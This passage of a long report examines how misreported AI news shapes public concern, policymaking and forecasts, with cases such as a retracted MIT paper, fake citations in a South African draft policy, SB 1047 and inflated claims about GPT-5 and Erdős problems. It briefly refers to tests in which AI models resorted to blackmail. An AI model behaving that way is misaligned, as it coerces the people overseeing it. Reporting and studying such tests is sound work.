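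Ratings of concern also can't show whether existential risk crowds out other problems in government or research funding. People can become more concerned about every risk at once, but a regulator with ten staff has to choose which ones to work on. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as if it were human, calls the question contested for this reason. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas make documented harms less visible. Hoes and Gilardi's result is evidence against distraction among individual readers, which is only part of the dispute.

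The experiments also do not show how long the effect lasts. Hoes and Gilardi report no later follow-up, and the quarter-point effect they measured straight after five alarming headlines could fade within the day or build up over years of similar headlines.

The experiment's bigger gap, for misreporting, is that it varied the subject of the headlines but not their accuracy. It shows how stories about catastrophe affect readers, but not whether distorted stories affect them differently from accurate ones. A natural next experiment would give one group an accurate report of an AI study and another group a distorted report of the same study, then ask both about AI's risks. Experiments are a small part of this field. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that nearly 60% relied on surveys, 12.4% (about 31)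 used survey experiments and 3.2% (about 8) analysed news.

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), most of whom work for advocacy groups, a campaign agency or a think tank, ran their own tests and argue that warnings of extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and can't see how the story involves them. They say concern rises more when messages deal with jobs, relationships or mental health. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi, since a headline can make a danger seem more plausible without prompting anyone to act.

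### What news stresses and what researchers stress

Even small effects of doomsday stories on readers could add up if such stories were common, but two studies by the same team suggest that they weren't, at least up to 2024. For *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 42,853 English-language articles published by outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. They used GPT-4o to identify 16,312 articles that described harms from AI and to sort the harms into categories. About half of those articles (50.6%) covered societal risks, such as lost jobs and election deception, and a third (32.9%) covered legal matters and rights. Existential risk came up in 7.2%, and environmental damage in 1.9%.

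The denominator here is articles about harms. Existential risk appeared in fewer than 3% of all the AI articles in the sample. It appeared in 9.1% of harm stories in right-leaning outlets and 6.8% in left-leaning ones. Right-leaning outlets in Oceania had the highest share anywhere, at 23.1%, but this figure is the least reliable. That percentage and the 61.5% they gave to societal risks are exactly what 3 and 8 articles out of 13 would produce.

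The model's sorting was rough, with an overall score of 0.60 against human coders, where 1 is perfect. The team therefore ranked only the six of twelve categories in which the model had found at least 70% of the cases that people had marked. Those six did not include technical failures of AI systems. The sample also leaves out articles behind paywalls and ends before the events of 2025 and 2026, including the blackmail tests and the cryptography findings.

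*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compares news with research by sorting news articles from six of the countries it covers under a scheme from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 classifications of AI risk. It concludes that researchers focus more on technical failures and news more on tangible harm to society, but gives limited numerical support for this. Misuse by malicious actors ranked second in the news and third in the academic papers. Misinformation ranked last of seven in the papers and higher in the news.

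Of the papers classifying AI risks, 46% mentioned misinformation, compared with about 20% of American and Australian news articles on AI harms. This is probably because a paper classifying risks tries to list them all, while a news story usually covers one event. Only the rankings are comparable, and moving from third to second is a small difference. A count of mentions also doesn't measure priority, since a researcher may list seven risks and think one of them matters more than the rest together.

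Even a large gap would not be an error. A local paper that reports every house fire but no falls on the stairs makes no false statement, although falls may injure more of its readers. Similarly, a journalist who writes about deepfakes but never about energy use has not misreported any source.

Emphasis can still shape risk perception if people treat the amount of coverage as a sign of the amount of danger. Correcting the emphasis would be harder than correcting a false number, though, because the right mix of coverage depends on evidence and also on values, such as whether someone cares more about jobs or children's safety.

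Political differences in coverage make this harder to read from polls, because two people who say they fear the misuse of AI could fear opposite things. In the six-country study, 43.1% of harm stories in right-leaning American outlets concerned malicious use, the highest share of any political group. Some of these stories described the government using AI to suppress conservative opinion, while left-leaning outlets described AI pushing far-right content on social media.

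### Polls without a benchmark

Americans are wary of AI. In October 2026, Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of adults held this view. In Pew's February survey of 5,119 adults, described in The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026), nearly two-thirds said AI was advancing too quickly and 40% expected it to make society worse. The two pollsters may have worded the question differently, but the similar results suggest that opinion changed little over eight months of heavy AI news. But a September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it, and were optimistic about scientific advances.

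General approval of AI may be less steady. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI* (2026) found 46% of Americans favourable to AI and 45% unfavourable in early October, against 42% and 51% a month before. The researchers put this under a heading that favourability was growing "as" people heard a mix of positive and negative news, but a poll that records both opinions and what people say they have heard can't establish that the news caused the change. The gap between favourable and unfavourable answers shifted by 10 points. If each poll had about 1,000 respondents, a common size, chance alone could account for a shift of up to about 8.

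None of these polls can show whether the public is too worried or not worried enough. Boutron and colleagues knew which way the stories about drug trials misled because researchers had measured what the treatments did. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey published in 2018 in which the median machine learning researcher gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would lead to outcomes such as human extinction. That estimate is an informed opinion about something that has never happened, and other experts give very different estimates.

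Even if everyone accepted the median researcher's 5% estimate of the chance of catastrophe, the polls could not be checked against it, because their questions are about things such as whether AI is moving too fast, not how probable people think a catastrophe is. Asking how concerned people are would not help. Passengers told that their plane had a 5% chance of crashing would all reasonably be "very concerned", so a poll full of very concerned people would fit both a public that agrees with the median researcher and one that thinks disaster is nearly certain. "Too fast" is vaguer still, since people can give that answer because of jobs or schoolwork without expecting anyone to die.

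Without a benchmark, people who disagree about the risk will also disagree about which way the news misleads. The editors of *Nature* are among those who think coverage inflates fear, and wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, experts complained that popular stories keep the public from understanding what AI can do now, although they blamed Hollywood and science fiction more than the press. On this view, the headlines about cognitive decline and blackmail are typical. The experiments give the view some support, because alarming headlines raise perceived danger a little. Two findings count against it: only 7% of harm stories mention existential risk, and people worry more about harms they can already see.

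Others think that coverage makes people complacent. A former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the *Nature* editorial is itself dismissive, and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. The title refers to the principle that the worse a possible outcome is, the less evidence people should need before looking into it seriously. The published version makes the same complaint about a *Washington Post* article that called existential risk "purely hypothetical" and quoted critics who compared the worry to a religion. Company publicity may also make people complacent, since many AI stories start from an industry announcement. So may the claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, if readers took it to mean that the technology is too weak to be dangerous.

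The evidence that positive or dismissive coverage lowers concern is weaker than the evidence that alarming headlines raise it. The closest thing to a test is Hoes and Gilardi's study, which showed one group only positive headlines but gives no estimate of how they affected people's fears. Nobody seems to have tested dismissive articles.

Both sides also face the problem that coverage and opinion respond to the same events. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises this problem with the claim that talk of extinction created the investment boom. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the rapid development that followed made people worry. Similarly, people may be warier of AI because they have used chatbots and seen colleagues lose work, and the headlines may only report what they already knew.

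The two positions could both be right, since blackmail headlines and stories about failed pilots might move their readers in opposite directions and leave the national average unchanged. The effect of a single story is also too small to show up in a poll. If one in ten adults saw a distorted headline, and it moved each of them by the quarter of a point that Hoes and Gilardi measured, the average on a five-point scale would rise by 0.025. Researchers would have to randomise who sees which version of a story, and survey the same people again weeks later, to detect that change and separate it from the effects of other events that month.

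## How misreported claims reach policymakers

A distorted story whose effect is too small to show up in a national poll can still matter if someone drafting a law reads it. Policymakers also leave better records than the public does. Researchers can often trace a claim into government through parliamentary transcripts, footnotes in agency reports, and successive drafts of bills. It is much harder to find out whether the claim affected policy.

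A claim can influence policy to four degrees, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

| Degree of influence | Evidence needed | Cases that got this far and no further |
|---|---|---|
| Someone repeats the claim in a debate or speech | A transcript or recording | An EU commissioner on AI and patents; US officials on DeepSeek's costs |
| An official document cites it | The document, with wording or a footnote that identifies the source | Two official uses of an MIT paper on materials science; South Africa's draft AI policy; US grant notices on teenage pregnancy |
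| It changes an official's view | The official's view before and after, and grounds for ruling out other causes | None |
| It changes a law | Successive drafts, and evidence that legislators would otherwise have kept the old text | None, though a claim about a California bill came close |

Zöe Franklin's speech to British MPs about the MIT essay study belongs in the first row, because the transcript shows only that she repeated inflated claims. Officials don't always go through these degrees in order. They may decide first and look for a citation afterwards, so a footnote is weak evidence that its source persuaded anyone.

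### The materials paper that MIT disowned

In November 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, posted the paper *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. It described 1,018 scientists at a large, unnamed American company, some of whom got an AI tool for designing new materials before their colleagues. It claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, that most of the benefit went to those who were already best at judging which ideas were worth testing, and that many scientists reported enjoying their work less.

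Futurism reported that the *Wall Street Journal*, *Nature* and *The Atlantic* had covered the paper and that Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, had called it "fantastic". A witness cited it in congressional testimony the month it appeared.

*An MIT Student Awed Top Economists With His AI Study*, by Dugan and Lahart in the *Wall Street Journal*, describes how the study was discredited. On 5 January 2025 the computer scientist Charles Elkan wrote to Acemoglu and his colleague David Autor. Elkan thought the tool sounded too good for its supposed date, and wondered why a company with such valuable software would keep quiet about it. He knew of only two American materials companies with enough scientists for the experiment, 3M and Corning. Both later told the *Journal* that they had not run it or shared any data. Corning had also complained to a United Nations agency about the web address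 corningresearch.com, which Toner-Rodgers had apparently registered.

Acemoglu and Autor took the case to MIT's discipline committee in February. On 16 May, MIT announced in *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". Privacy law prevents MIT from publishing its review's findings. Toner-Rodgers told other students that the data were real and that, after the company wanted to pull out, he had faked only the agreement to use them.

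Most reporters described the paper accurately. The failure came earlier, when senior economists, including a Nobel laureate, praised its results without checking the data. Reporters then had that praise in place of peer review.

The two best-known official citations came while MIT was investigating. On 27 March 2025 the analyst Elizabeth Weber Handwerker summarised the paper for members of Congress in the Congressional Research Service's *Case Studies of How Generative Artificial Intelligence is Changing Work* (2025). She contrasted it with two studies in which AI had helped less experienced workers most, and concluded that much was still unknown about who would be affected. She reported the 44% gain as a finding and said the company had fired 3% of its scientists, but did not mention that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

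Five days later, in *The transformative power of AI*, European Central Bank (ECB) president Lagarde (2025) cited the paper as one of three studies showing that high performers gain most when AI helps with complex work. She expected labour market inequality to rise as a result. Neither institution could have known about MIT's confidential review. The confidentiality protected a student whom MIT had not yet judged, but it left officials relying for about three months on a paper that its most prominent supporters already doubted.

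The two institutions handled the correction very differently. The Congressional Research Service issued a new version dated 16 May, the day of MIT's statement, which removed the study and quoted the warning not to rely on it. It should also have removed Handwerker's statement that the findings "highlight how much is still unknown" about which workers AI will affect, because the two remaining studies point the same way. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* lists both institutions as having cited the paper but omits the Congressional Research Service's correction.

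The ECB's web page still cited the paper in July 2026 with no correction. A correction would barely have weakened Lagarde's point, since the other two studies she cited, on running a business and on investing, support the same sentence.

On 25 September 2025, four months after MIT's statement, the EU's research commissioner, Ekaterina Zaharieva, said in a speech that AI "could drive patent filings up by almost 40%" in materials science. Science|Business (2025) asked several materials scientists where the number might have come from, and none knew of any source except Toner-Rodgers's 39%. A Commission spokesperson did not deny that this was the source, but pointed to an article in *Nature* that doesn't discuss AI's effect on patents. The claim was still on the Commission's website when Science|Business published its story.

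Zaharieva's speech is a worse case than Lagarde's because the retraction was already public and widely reported. Leaving out that the university had disowned the result resembles dropping a condition from a claim. The speech came shortly before the launch of an EU strategy on AI in science, and the Commission had set aside nearly €100 million for projects in 2026 and 2027. But using AI to speed up science was already one of Zaharieva's priorities, and there is no sign that the patent figure changed the budget.

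### Sources that never existed

South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy, which the communications department published for comment on 10 April 2026. The draft proposed a national AI commission, an ethics board and a regulator. The news site News24 then found that some of the draft's academic sources were fictitious.

The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft AI policy on 26 April. He said in a statement, reprinted in full in Fasken's *The Hallucinatory Irony of it All* (2026), that "the most plausible explanation" was that staff had included AI-generated citations without checking them. Tech Newsday's *South Africa withdraws AI policy draft after fake academic sources discovered* (2026) reported that "at least six" of the 67 sources were fake, while ITWeb (2026) reported "as many as six". Tech Newsday also wrongly credited officials with discovering the fake sources,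 which journalists had found. Reuters' headline, *South Africa withdraws AI policy due to fake AI-generated sources* (2026), left out the word "draft", which could lead a reader to think that South Africa had scrapped rules already in force.

The cabinet approved the draft policy with the invented papers still in it, on either 25 March or 1 April (the African News Agency (2026) gives both dates). The papers probably didn't shape the policy, though. Lawyers at Fasken noted that the draft was based on a framework the government had issued in August 2024, and expected the next version to go in much the same direction. The discovery of the fake sources had a larger effect. The department suspended two officials and now aims to publish a new draft for comment in January 2027, nine months after the first.

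Scroll.in described this as the first time a government had withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations, though such material had appeared in official papers before. Another case, about health policy, reached a federal court in Washington that summer. The US Department of Health and Human Services had rewritten the conditions for grants to prevent teenage pregnancy, requiring every programme to teach "body literacy", meaning an understanding of how a healthy body works. On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper wrote that the studies cited for this requirement "appear either not to exist or not to support" the department's claims, "a hallmark of AI-generated citations".

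Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyer found two of the seven footnotes citing articles that appeared to be invented. Three others named real authors but the wrong journals, and the nearest real articles did not support the claims. Nobody challenged the remaining two. Crosscheck later writes that five of the seven "were not real", which exaggerates its own count of two apparently invented articles.

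Cooper (2026), in *Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, blocked the policy only in part and only until a final ruling, so the department could still win. HealthDay (2026) presented the missing studies as central to the decision, but Cooper also had an objection that did not depend on whether the citations were genuine. Congress reserved three-quarters of the money for programmes already proven effective, and the department had admitted a "near absence" of national standards for teaching body literacy.

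Crosscheck argues that the false citations appeared exactly where the law required evidence and the department had none. If so, the department had chosen its policy before anyone looked for studies to support it. The false citations could also have come from an employee using a chatbot carelessly. Under either explanation, the invented studies did not persuade anyone to adopt the policy.

### DeepSeek and the chip controls

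Many reports mistook DeepSeek's figure of about $6 million for the full cost of developing its model, and the number entered an existing debate over US restrictions on selling the most powerful AI chips to China. Both sides could cite it as evidence that DeepSeek had matched American models cheaply. Opponents could then argue that the controls were useless because a leading model needed few chips, while supporters could argue that China was closer behind than previously thought and that Washington should tighten the controls.

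American politicians took up the story within days. On 27 January 2025 President Trump told House Republicans in Florida that a Chinese company had found a "much less expensive" method of AI, and called this both a positive development and a wake-up call. On 29 January Howard Lutnick, then the nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that DeepSeek had taken American technology and got round the controls, and said tariffs should back up the controls. That week John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, asked the White House to consider restricting the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls.

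Trump repeated the idea of cheap AI but not the figure. Lutnick and the two representatives based their arguments on DeepSeek's use of American technology and chips, which would have worried them whatever the company had spent. By the start of February, David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, had publicly called the figure "highly misleading" because it excluded research and hardware. He cited SemiAnalysis's estimate that DeepSeek had spent over $1 billion on its computing cluster. If anyone at the top of American AI policy had accepted the misreading, it therefore lasted about a week there.

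In April a House subcommittee held a hearing on DeepSeek, according to a transcript published by Tech Policy Press. The same month the administration began to require licences for sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and in July it told the company that it would grant them. The $6 million figure can't explain both decisions, since it hadn't changed in between. A researcher would need memos or testimony from the officials involved to show that the figure influenced either decision, and would have to separate its effect from that of DeepSeek's real success.

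### Do research findings change politicians' minds?

*How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) found that research findings can change policymakers' beliefs and decisions, using experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one experiment, mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In another, the researchers told some mayors about evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. Informing a mayor raised the chance that the municipality sent such letters by 10 percentage points. Neither experiment concerned AI or used false findings.

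This is the best evidence that studies can influence policy, but it also gives a reason to worry about misreporting. The mayors gave more weight to larger studies but did not distinguish between research from rich and poor countries, even though where a study took place can limit how far its results apply. A politician who ignores a study's location when the researchers state it will hardly notice when a news story leaves it out.

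The Brazilian result probably overstates how easily one study could change rules for AI companies, which are far more contentious than a reminder letter. A reminder letter is cheap and has no organised opponents, and a mayor can order one without persuading a legislature or disappointing a party.

Other research suggests that officials often fail to act even on sound findings. DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024), in *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, followed 73 randomised trials that 30 American cities had run on their own communications, such as letters to residents. The cities adopted the tested version after 27% of the trials, and the strength of the evidence hardly predicted which versions they adopted. Adoption depended more on whether the city had already been sending that kind of message.

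Politicians also tend to interpret evidence in line with their existing opinions. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports this tendency in survey experiments with 954 Danish politicians, and giving them more evidence made the bias stronger. A distorted AI story may therefore strengthen an official's position more often than reverse it, which would make its effect hard to see in votes. Showing officials and members of the public accurate or distorted reports of the same AI study would test this.

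### California's SB 1047 and the threat of prison

The strongest case for an effect on legislation involves misdescriptions of SB 1047, a bill that California state senator Scott Wiener introduced in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to take precautions against disasters, such as an attack that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May (Fortune, 2024).

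In June the startup incubator Y Combinator organised a letter against California's AI regulation bill. According to Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*, the letter warned that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse" of their software. The claim was based on the bill's requirement that developers certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying with its safety standards, according to *‘Little Tech’ brings a big flex to Sacramento* (2024).

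The June text did not support the letter. In California, perjury means wilfully stating as true something one knows to be false. A developer who tested a model, honestly judged it safe and turned out to be wrong would not have committed perjury, but one who certified that the company had taken the required precautions, knowing it had skipped them, might have. Wiener correctly called the claim "categorically false", but he went slightly too far in saying that the bill was not "going to send anyone to prison", because a developer who lied in the certificate could have faced prosecution.

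The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz made a narrower claim on its website, that "misrepresenting a model's capabilities" to the new regulator could mean jail for perjury. This is much closer to the text, but it leaves out that the misrepresentation had to be made knowingly. Some critics made a better argument, that the safety standards were too vague for developers to know what they were swearing to. Vague standards would not have turned honest mistakes into perjury, but they might still have frightened developers, which a legislator could reasonably have objected to.

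The dispute over civil liability was less one-sided. Representative Zoe Lofgren warned in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats (2024) that SB 1047 would hold a model's original developer liable when someone else misused it, so companies would stop releasing open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. She also objected that developers would have to add "kill switches". Wiener disputed several of her claims in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024).

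Lofgren was partly right about liability, since developers did keep some responsibility for modified versions of their models. But they had to take reasonable care, and were not automatically liable for every misuse. The shutdown requirement covered only copies that a developer controlled, not those that other people had downloaded. The prediction that companies would stop releasing open models cannot be checked against the text of the bill. Nor can much of the reply that Andreessen Horowitz (2024) sent to Wiener on 2 August, which predicted that the bill would hinder innovation and weaken America's lead.

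On 15 August Wiener announced amendments, one of which replaced the criminal penalty for perjury with a civil one. He explained that opponents had misrepresented the provision and that a civil penalty would deter lying well enough. By his own account, a misdescription helped to change the bill, although he never accepted the prison claim. The clause had become a liability in the debate, and he may also have been glad to concede something that mattered little to him, since he made several larger concessions to industry at the same time.

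Both houses passed the amended bill at the end of August despite the claim, but opposition kept growing outside the legislature. The opinion piece *Lies and deception* points out that OpenAI's letter against the bill cited the opposition of Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and other members of Congress. It treats Pelosi's calling the bill "ill informed" as another falsehood, but she was entitled to make that judgement. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, listed misleading claims about perjury, the shutdown requirement, how confident developers had to be about safety, and which developers the bill covered. It urged Governor Gavin Newsom to base his decision on the bill's actual text.

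Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his veto message he wrote that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not consider whether a system was used in high-risk settings. He did not mention prison or perjury. His first objection, that the bill left out smaller models, is nearly the opposite of the warning that it would crush startups.

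A veto message may not include all of a governor's reasons. Newsom had said at a conference earlier that month that he worried about a "chilling effect", particularly on open-source developers. If misdescriptions of the bill influenced him, they most likely did so by adding to this worry, since exaggerated accounts of liability and kill switches encouraged it. But he could also have had the same concern after reading the bill carefully, as some AI researchers did. Kohler and Klaus (2024) wrote in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that the bill had exposed divisions within the AI community.

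Nobody seems to have documented an AI law that changed because of a misreport. The closest case is Wiener's perjury amendment, but the bill it amended never took effect. Undocumented cases could easily exist, because legislators rarely record why they dropped a clause or didn't introduce a bill.

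## How misreported claims affect forecasts

Legislators rarely record how much a news story changed their views, but forecasters state their beliefs as probabilities. Anyone can therefore use Bayes' rule, a theorem for revising a probability given new evidence, to calculate how much a report should have changed a forecast. The most important input is how often a similar report would appear if the claim were false.

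### What an unreliable report is worth

Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance to the claim that an AI model has solved a famous problem, then reads a report that it has. Suppose also that such a report would appear 90% of the time if the claim were true and 30% of the time if it were false. Out of 100 claims like this, journalists would report 27 of the 30 true ones and 21 of the 70 false ones. Since 27 of those 48 reports are true, the forecast should rise to 56%.

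The calculation is quicker with odds. A 30% chance is odds of 3 to 7. The report is 3 times as likely if the claim is true (90%) as if it is false (30%), so the likelihood ratio is 3. Multiplying the odds by 3 gives 9 to 7, which is again 56%.

If journalists report 60% of the 70 false claims, 42 of them get into the news. Only 27 of the 69 reports are then true, so the forecast should rise to just 39%. The likelihood ratio has halved to 1.5, though the story might be word for word the same.

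If the forecaster sees the story in three places and treats each as a separate report with a ratio of 3, the combined ratio is 27, the odds become 81 to 7, and the forecast reaches 92%. That would be right if three newsrooms had each checked the claim independently, because a false claim would get past all three only 2.7% of the time (30% of 30% of 30%). But if two of them copied the first, a false claim that gets past the first newsroom appears in all three, so the copies add no evidence and the forecast should stay at 56%. Many real cases fall somewhere in between, such as when a second reporter starts from the first story but also calls an outside expert.

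In the Cardiff study of health news, when a paper had not claimed a cause, 18% of stories claimed one anyway if the press release was careful, and 81% did if the release exaggerated. If reporters pass on 90% of the causal claims that papers do make, a reader who starts out 30% confident that a paper claims a cause should move to 68% after seeing the claim in a story that followed a careful release, but only to 32% if the release exaggerated. Nobody has published comparable rates for AI news.

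### GPT-5 and the Erdős problems

The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that tracks the hundreds of mathematical problems Paul Erdős left behind. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers reported GPT-5's results on some of them. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the claim grew as they passed it on. After a modest first post, the mathematician Mark Sellke wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems "listed as open" and made partial progress on eleven others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, then announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems.

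Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already solved the problems, and "open" on the website meant only that Bloom didn't know of such a paper. Sellke's phrase was therefore accurate, and Weil's was false. *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (Nusca, 2025) reported that Weil deleted the post and that OpenAI staff who had spread it apologised. The Decoder noted that other OpenAI researchers had echoed the claim. A forecaster who treated each researcher's statement as independent evidence would have counted the same searches several times.

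Suppose a forecaster in October 2025 gave a 30% chance that AI would prove a major open result by the end of 2026, then raised it to 56% because of Weil's post. After Bloom's correction, the forecast should have returned to about 30%. It might reasonably have dropped slightly lower, on the reasoning that OpenAI would have publicized a real proof if it had one.

Much of the commentary could have led readers to lower their forecasts further. Nusca asked whether GPT-5 was the next Carl Friedrich Gauss, one of the greatest mathematicians in history, and answered "Not so much." That fairly described what GPT-5 had done that month. But a reader who took it as a prediction that AI would not do original mathematics, and gave it a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1 against, would have lowered a 30% forecast to 12.5%. Finding old papers is a different task from proving theorems, so GPT-5's success at the first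 was little evidence that it would fail at the second.

Later results undermined the dismissal. In May 2026 GPT-5.5 Pro solved Erdős's unit distance problem, a central question in geometry since 1946 (Aaronson, *Dispatches from the possibly last days of human relevance*). On 6 October OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems it is computationally impractical to improve even slightly on the standard approximation (Aaronson, *The Mathocalypse*, 2026). In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes a dinner the night before at which somebody asked whether such a proof was still several years away.

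Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score. For an event that happens, the score is the square of the gap between the forecast and 100%, so lower is better. Here the dismissive forecaster scores 0.77 and the one who returned to 30% scores 0.49. The one who believed Weil and never saw the correction does best, with 0.19. That was luck, because the false report happened to move the forecast towards the actual outcome. One question isn't enough to tell good reasoning from luck, so researchers grade forecasters on dozens.

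Forecasters had some reason to stop trusting OpenAI's announcements after October 2025, but they should still have believed the Unique Games proof. It came with a version for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. If one false claim in a hundred could come with a proof that Lean accepts, the same 30% forecast would rise to 97%. The human-readable paper was much less helpful. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, found it impossible to read without AI help and thought many of its citations were irrelevant.

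Headlines misled people about expert opinion too. Aaronson used "stochastic parrots", a dismissive name for language models, as a joke about the critics who coined and repeated it. Many people on social media took it literally and criticised Aaronson for belittling the models. Anyone tallying experts' views from headlines would have counted Aaronson among the sceptics, the opposite of what the post meant. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson complains of sceptics who respond to each AI result by saying nobody ever denied it was possible, then name a new test. Forecasts that state a probability and a date make it harder to do this.

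### What the "5% chance" of extinction measures

Forecasts can also be misreported. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey, conducted in the autumn of 2023, of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. People usually cite it as showing that AI researchers see "a 5% chance" of human extinction.

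The 5% is the median answer to a question about how likely it was that progress in AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Grace and colleagues also asked three related questions.

| What respondents gave a probability for | People | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
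| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same outcomes | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, with extinction as the example, if AI comes to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

"Extinction" is too narrow a label for the first three rows, because a respondent who expects people to survive forever under the control of machines would also give a high answer. "A 5% chance" also hides how much the researchers disagree. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave a probability of at least 10%, and a minority of very high answers makes the mean in the first row three times the median.

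Question wording also affects survey forecasts. Extinction or disempowerment caused by losing control of AI can't be more probable than extinction or disempowerment caused by AI in any way. Yet the median estimate for the loss-of-control question was twice as high, both in 2023 and in the team's 2022 survey. Different people answered the two questions, but the gap is probably an effect of the wording because it appeared in both years. Someone could accurately quote either 5% or 10% from the 2023 survey.

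Grace and colleagues caution that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", because the respondents know AI but have no special skill at forecasting. Only 15% of the people they contacted took part.

Later writers have quoted the survey with varying care. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives "a mean 14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", which keeps the type of average and the time limit but omits that the question also covered disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact question, the median, the mean and the number of respondents in one sentence. It compares the survey with the audience at a Harvard event, whose average answer was 50.5%, and notes that people who choose to attend such an event are not typical.

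The survey's dates for human-level AI are even easier to misuse. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but for every *occupation* the date was 2116. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain a gap of about 70 years between two such similar questions. A writer could cite the same survey for "AI researchers expect machines to beat humans at everything by 2047" or "AI researchers think full automation is 90 years away". The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years put the 50% point for tasks 17 years away, while those given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away.

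Survey organisers can misreport their own questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how well people predict, runs a panel of AI experts called LEAP. One of its reports stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. The blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, pointed out that the panel had been asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose "rapid" in 2030. An expert who thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, should answer 26% (90% of 20, plus 10% of 80). The real gap between the two figures could be larger or smaller, and at least one panellist admitted to misreading the question. FRI corrected the wording. Its researchers defended asking about the panel, because they can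 score those answers in 2030, and said the error had little effect on the report's main findings.

### AI 2027 as a firm date

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems automate AI research and become far more capable than people. Many readers took the title as a prediction. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by one of the co-authors on Astral Codex Ten the same day, had explained that 2027 was Kokotajlo's modal year, the single most likely one. His median had already moved to 2028, and the rest of the team had later dates. The post suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning one faster than roughly four in five of the futures the team imagined.

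The most likely year in a forecast (the mode) and the median can be years apart. Suppose someone gives AI a 20% chance of reaching some milestone in 2027, 15% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and a 50% chance spread thinly over later years. Then 2027 is the most likely year, but the median is the end of 2029, and there is an 80% chance that AI doesn't reach the milestone in 2027.

When the AI Futures Project published a new model and longer timeline estimates at the end of 2025, several newspapers reported that the doomsday date had slipped. Inc's headline began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists the errors. The forecasters had never been confident of 2027. The *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others compared the old mode (the single most likely year) with the new model's result from median settings.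 Some also attributed to Daniel Kokotajlo a result on the project's website that used his colleague Eli Lifland's settings. The dates are for AI capability milestones, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI), not the end of humanity.

| Forecaster | Median for AGI, April 2025 | Median for AGI, January 2026 | Change |
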